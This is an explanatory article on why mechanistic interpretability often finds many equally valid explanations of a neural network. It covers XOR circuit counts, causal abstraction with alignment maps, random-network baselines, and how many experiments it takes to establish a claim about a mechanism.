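The other search started with formulas for the gate and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. The researchers tested each match with interchange interventions: they ran the network on one input, replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output was what the formula predicted. A match had to pass this test for every pair of inputs.

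| Average per network | Basic setup | Noise added to training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute the gate perfectly | 52.3 | 28.6 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 |
| Interpretations in total | 107,000 | 285,000 |
| Formulas that match the network | 2.70 | 2.56 |
| Ways to match formulas to neurons | 9.86 | 9.89 |

The circuit and interpretation counts are lower bounds, because the search skipped the larger circuits. Noise in training roughly halved the number of circuits but more than doubled the number of interpretations, and it had no significant effect on the search that started with formulas. (The paper's main text describes noise as part of the basic setup, while the appendix with these figures treats the basic setup as noise-free.)

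Méloux and colleagues also trained 100 networks on inputs with unequal, randomly chosen frequencies. The more skewed the frequencies were, the more circuits and total interpretations they found, though each circuit had fewer interpretations. The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size, because the fitted line gives a negative number of circuits when all four inputs are equally common. Again, they found no significant effect with the search that started with formulas.

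As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but did not make the interpretation unique.

### How different the explanations are

The 107,000 circuits per network are not all fundamentally different explanations. Circuits did not have to be minimal, so a working circuit and the same circuit with a superfluous connection count separately.

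Some of the formulas are also very similar. The paper lists every match for one XOR network, where four of the 56 candidate formulas passed. All four compute whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is, then combine the results. Two of them are "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", which state the same condition in different words. One could reasonably call these a single algorithm.

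In that network, either of two neurons could hold the value of "at least one input is 1". This ambiguity about location is harder to dismiss, because a researcher who wanted to ablate that value would need to know whether the network uses one of these neurons or both.

Exhaustive searches of this kind are impossible in large networks, but there is evidence that the problem persists in them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but have the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

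Separately trained networks can also behave alike but differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. For each network, it identified the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another input changed the output accordingly more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. On the John and Mary task, with a threshold of 95%, five language models that differed only in their random seed needed two or three attention heads.

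### Mapping any algorithm onto a network

Méloux and colleagues matched each intermediate value to particular neurons. A more general method, causal abstraction, allows a value to be spread across a whole layer. The researcher chooses a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that rewrites a layer's vector h in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. An interchange intervention then has four steps:

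1. Compute φ(h) for one input.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to a variable with their values from another input.
3. Apply the inverse function, φ⁻¹, to get an ordinary vector for that layer.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A score of 100% supposedly shows that the network implements the algorithm.

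*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this conclusion fails if φ can be arbitrarily complex. Under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves the network's task has an alignment map that gives it a perfect score. The theorem covers swaps whose values come from running actual inputs, possibly with earlier swaps in place, which is how researchers normally apply the method.

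| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. | True of text and digital images. |
| No two inputs produce the same vector in any layer. | Proved for transformers with random initial weights, with probability one and exact arithmetic. Other networks can break it. |
| From every layer, some vector leads to each possible output. | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice. |
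| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer. | Likely for a large network and a short algorithm. |
| The network solves the task. | Necessary because the algorithm has to give the same outputs as the network. |

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms for the task the network performs. The theorem shows that, under the method, a network that adds numbers would count as implementing every addition algorithm that fits inside it. It does not show that the network also multiplies numbers.

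The result depends most on the second of the five assumptions, that a layer's vector always determines the input. Such a vector also determines every intermediate value that any algorithm would compute from that input. Circuit 2 violates this assumption. Its intermediate values are 0 and 0 both when A and B are both 0 and when A and B are both 1, so no mapping can recover "A or B" from them. If one value were 0.001 instead of 0 in one of those cases, a sufficiently complex mapping could recover "A or B".

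The proof turns φ into something like a lookup table. This mapping gives each input's vector new coordinates, each of which is enough on its own to identify the input, so any variable can be read from any coordinate. Swapping coordinates usually creates a combination that no input would produce, and φ⁻¹ can be defined freely on such combinations. The proof defines it to return a vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. The mapping therefore computes the algorithm's answer, and the rest of the network only converts the resulting vector into an output.

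### Limits on the mapping

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a mapping from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They used language models of 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for the John and Mary task that first determines the order of the names. With a complex enough mapping, the score was close to 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. For the 410-million-parameter model, it stayed close to 100% throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

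One reply is to restrict φ, for example to linear mappings, which can rotate a layer's coordinates but can't act as a lookup table. The theorem doesn't apply to linear mappings. In the same model, their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached a perfect score only by the end of training. The restriction therefore restored much of the difference in score between a model that had learned the task and one that hadn't.

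Sutter and colleagues accept this point but say it relies on an assumption about how networks store information. There is evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly, as other researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. If a linear mapping fails, it may be because the network doesn't use the algorithm, or because it stores the variables in a form the mapping can't capture. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow, and recommend deciding case by case.

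Another limit is to test the mapping on new inputs. A complex mapping trained on sentences with one set of names scored low on sentences with different names. A lookup table would fail in the same way, whereas a mapping that had found a general mechanism for handling names should still work. This test can detect memorised mappings without assuming that information is stored linearly, but its result again depends on which inputs the researcher chooses.

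### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Several of the field's methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

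The paper shows this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's vectors. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than random guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review contain a lot of information about its sentiment, and enough of this survives a pass through random layers for a probe to use.

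The same comparison gave a more positive result for grammar. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better on BERT's middle layers than on the random copies, but this margin was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always guessed the most common category.

To apply this test to other methods, a researcher runs the whole analysis on B randomised networks as well as on the real one, and calculates

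p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. A small value is evidence that the finding depends on something the network learned, but it doesn't show that only one explanation fits. The paper therefore calls this test a low bar.

### Findings as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating every finding as an estimate about a network together with an input distribution, so a researcher has to state the distribution.

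The researcher also states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. The questions can include what the network would do after an ablation. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of the discrepancy between the network's answer to q and the answer that e predicts.

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, counting explanations as the same if they differ only in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

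This helps to explain the other results in this section. Questions about outputs alone do not distinguish the two XOR circuits, but one question about an ablation does. Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers the case where the allowed explanations include arbitrarily complex mappings. Adding questions or allowing fewer explanations can only reduce the number of explanations that answer every question correctly. But a researcher could exclude every explanation except a favourite, so the choice of which explanations to allow needs a justification.

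### Whether a unique explanation is necessary

If two explanations give the right output on every input in a set, someone who only wants to predict outputs on that set may not need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

Circuits 1 and 2 have the same outputs, but deleting one of their parts has different consequences in each, and further training could also change them differently. Anyone who plans to change the network therefore needs an explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions as well as the outputs.

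Simplicity can rule out some explanations, and ARC's surprise accounting is one way to penalise complicated ones. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an explanation, and sometimes several explanations are equally simple. Suppose two neurons each copy the same signal, and the output is 1 if either is active. "The output depends only on neuron 1" is as simple as "the output depends only on neuron 2", and each neuron is sufficient on its own to produce the output.

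Interventions can settle this case. As with backup heads, ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, which contradicts both explanations. The correct explanation includes both neurons, even though it is less simple. The choice of replacement values still matters. In one experiment in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, replacing activations with zeros led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing them with values from other inputs.

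Stability is another possible criterion. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that a circuit can change substantially when the examples used to find it are replaced with equivalent ones, and seeks guarantees against this. A stable result is easier to reproduce, but a method could also be stable because it always picks the same one of several equally good circuits.

He and colleagues calculate how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let D* be the average information per experiment, under the best choice of experiments, that separates the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. Establishing the claim with an error probability of at most α then takes an average of at least

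ln(1/α) / D*

experiments. If D* is 0.01 and α is 0.05, this is about 300. If the experiments only record outputs and a mechanism with identical outputs would make the claim false, D* is zero and no number of experiments is enough.

Interventions established 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Each claim was much narrower than a description of an algorithm. A typical claim is that some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer to a task. This can be true even if several sets meet this description, so a researcher can establish it without deciding which set is "the" circuit.
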